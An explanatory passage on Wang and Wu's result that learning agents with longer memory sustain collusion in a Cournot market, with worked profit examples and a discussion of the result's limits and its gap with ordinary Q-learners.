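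Longer recall helps when one period of punishment is too short to deter cheating. In the Cournot market from the first section, each firm earns 16 at the Nash equilibrium and 18 if both restrict output to 3 units. A firm that cheats by making 4.5 units gains 2.25 once. It loses only 2 from one period of Nash output, so the firms need two periods of punishment and must remember two signals. If they see each other's output exactly, two periods deter cheating when the discount factor is above about 0.67.

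In Wang and Wu's proof, the firms produce the collusive quantities unless one of the last few signals shows that a firm departed from the plan, in which case they produce the Nash quantities. The signals show each firm's output with some noise, which must almost always be smaller than half a step on the grid of possible outputs. For patient firms with a long enough memory, this strategy is then an equilibrium with profits close to the collusive level. The learning rule may select a different equilibrium, but because it maximises the worst-off firm's payoff, the worst-off firm there must do at least about as well.

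The theorem requires some set of outputs that gives every firm more than its Nash profit. If recall is long enough, firms are patient enough and noise is low enough, some choice of learning parameters makes every stochastically stable outcome give the worst-off firm more than the Nash benchmark. If the firms have identical costs, each firm's profit can get arbitrarily close to the maximum possible with equal outputs, which is 18 in the example.

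The benchmark is the lowest Nash profit of any firm, so the theorem does not guarantee that each firm earns more than its own Nash profit. Suppose one of the two firms has a unit cost of 3. At the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost firm earns 25 and the other earns 4. If they took turns as monopolist, with the low-cost firm selling 36 percent of the time, each would average about 13. If the firms can sustain this arrangement, the rule selects it over the Nash equilibrium, although the low-cost firm's profit falls by almost half. Buyers would pay 6 or 7.5, depending on which firm was selling, instead of 5.

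### How far "inevitable" reaches

Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under these conditions, which include the learning rule itself. All the firms must use the rule, start and end their epochs together, and know enough about the market to calculate best responses. They must also restart the market repeatedly with an empty history to test beliefs about the first few periods, when there are not yet L signals to remember. Competing sellers can't restart their market this way. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the rule needs model information and coordination, and name decentralised versions as future work.

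Memory favours collusion but also slows the search for it. In the High-Low game with one period of recall, an agent that draws beliefs uniformly has about one chance in 40,000 of coming within a tolerance of 0.1 of win-stay, lose-shift in all four states. With two periods there are sixteen states, and the chance of coming equally close to a given deterministic policy is about 4 in 10<sup>19</sup>. Wang and Wu compare only where agents with different recall lengths end up, not how long they take to get there.

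The result also does not carry over to ordinary Q-learners. They hold no beliefs about rivals, revise their estimates every period, and under ε-greedy explore as often in a profitable cartel as in a price war. Boltzmann exploration also depends only on the gaps between an agent's estimates, not on how high the estimates are. A closer real-world counterpart might be a manager who leaves the pricing software alone while profits are good and replaces it when they disappoint.
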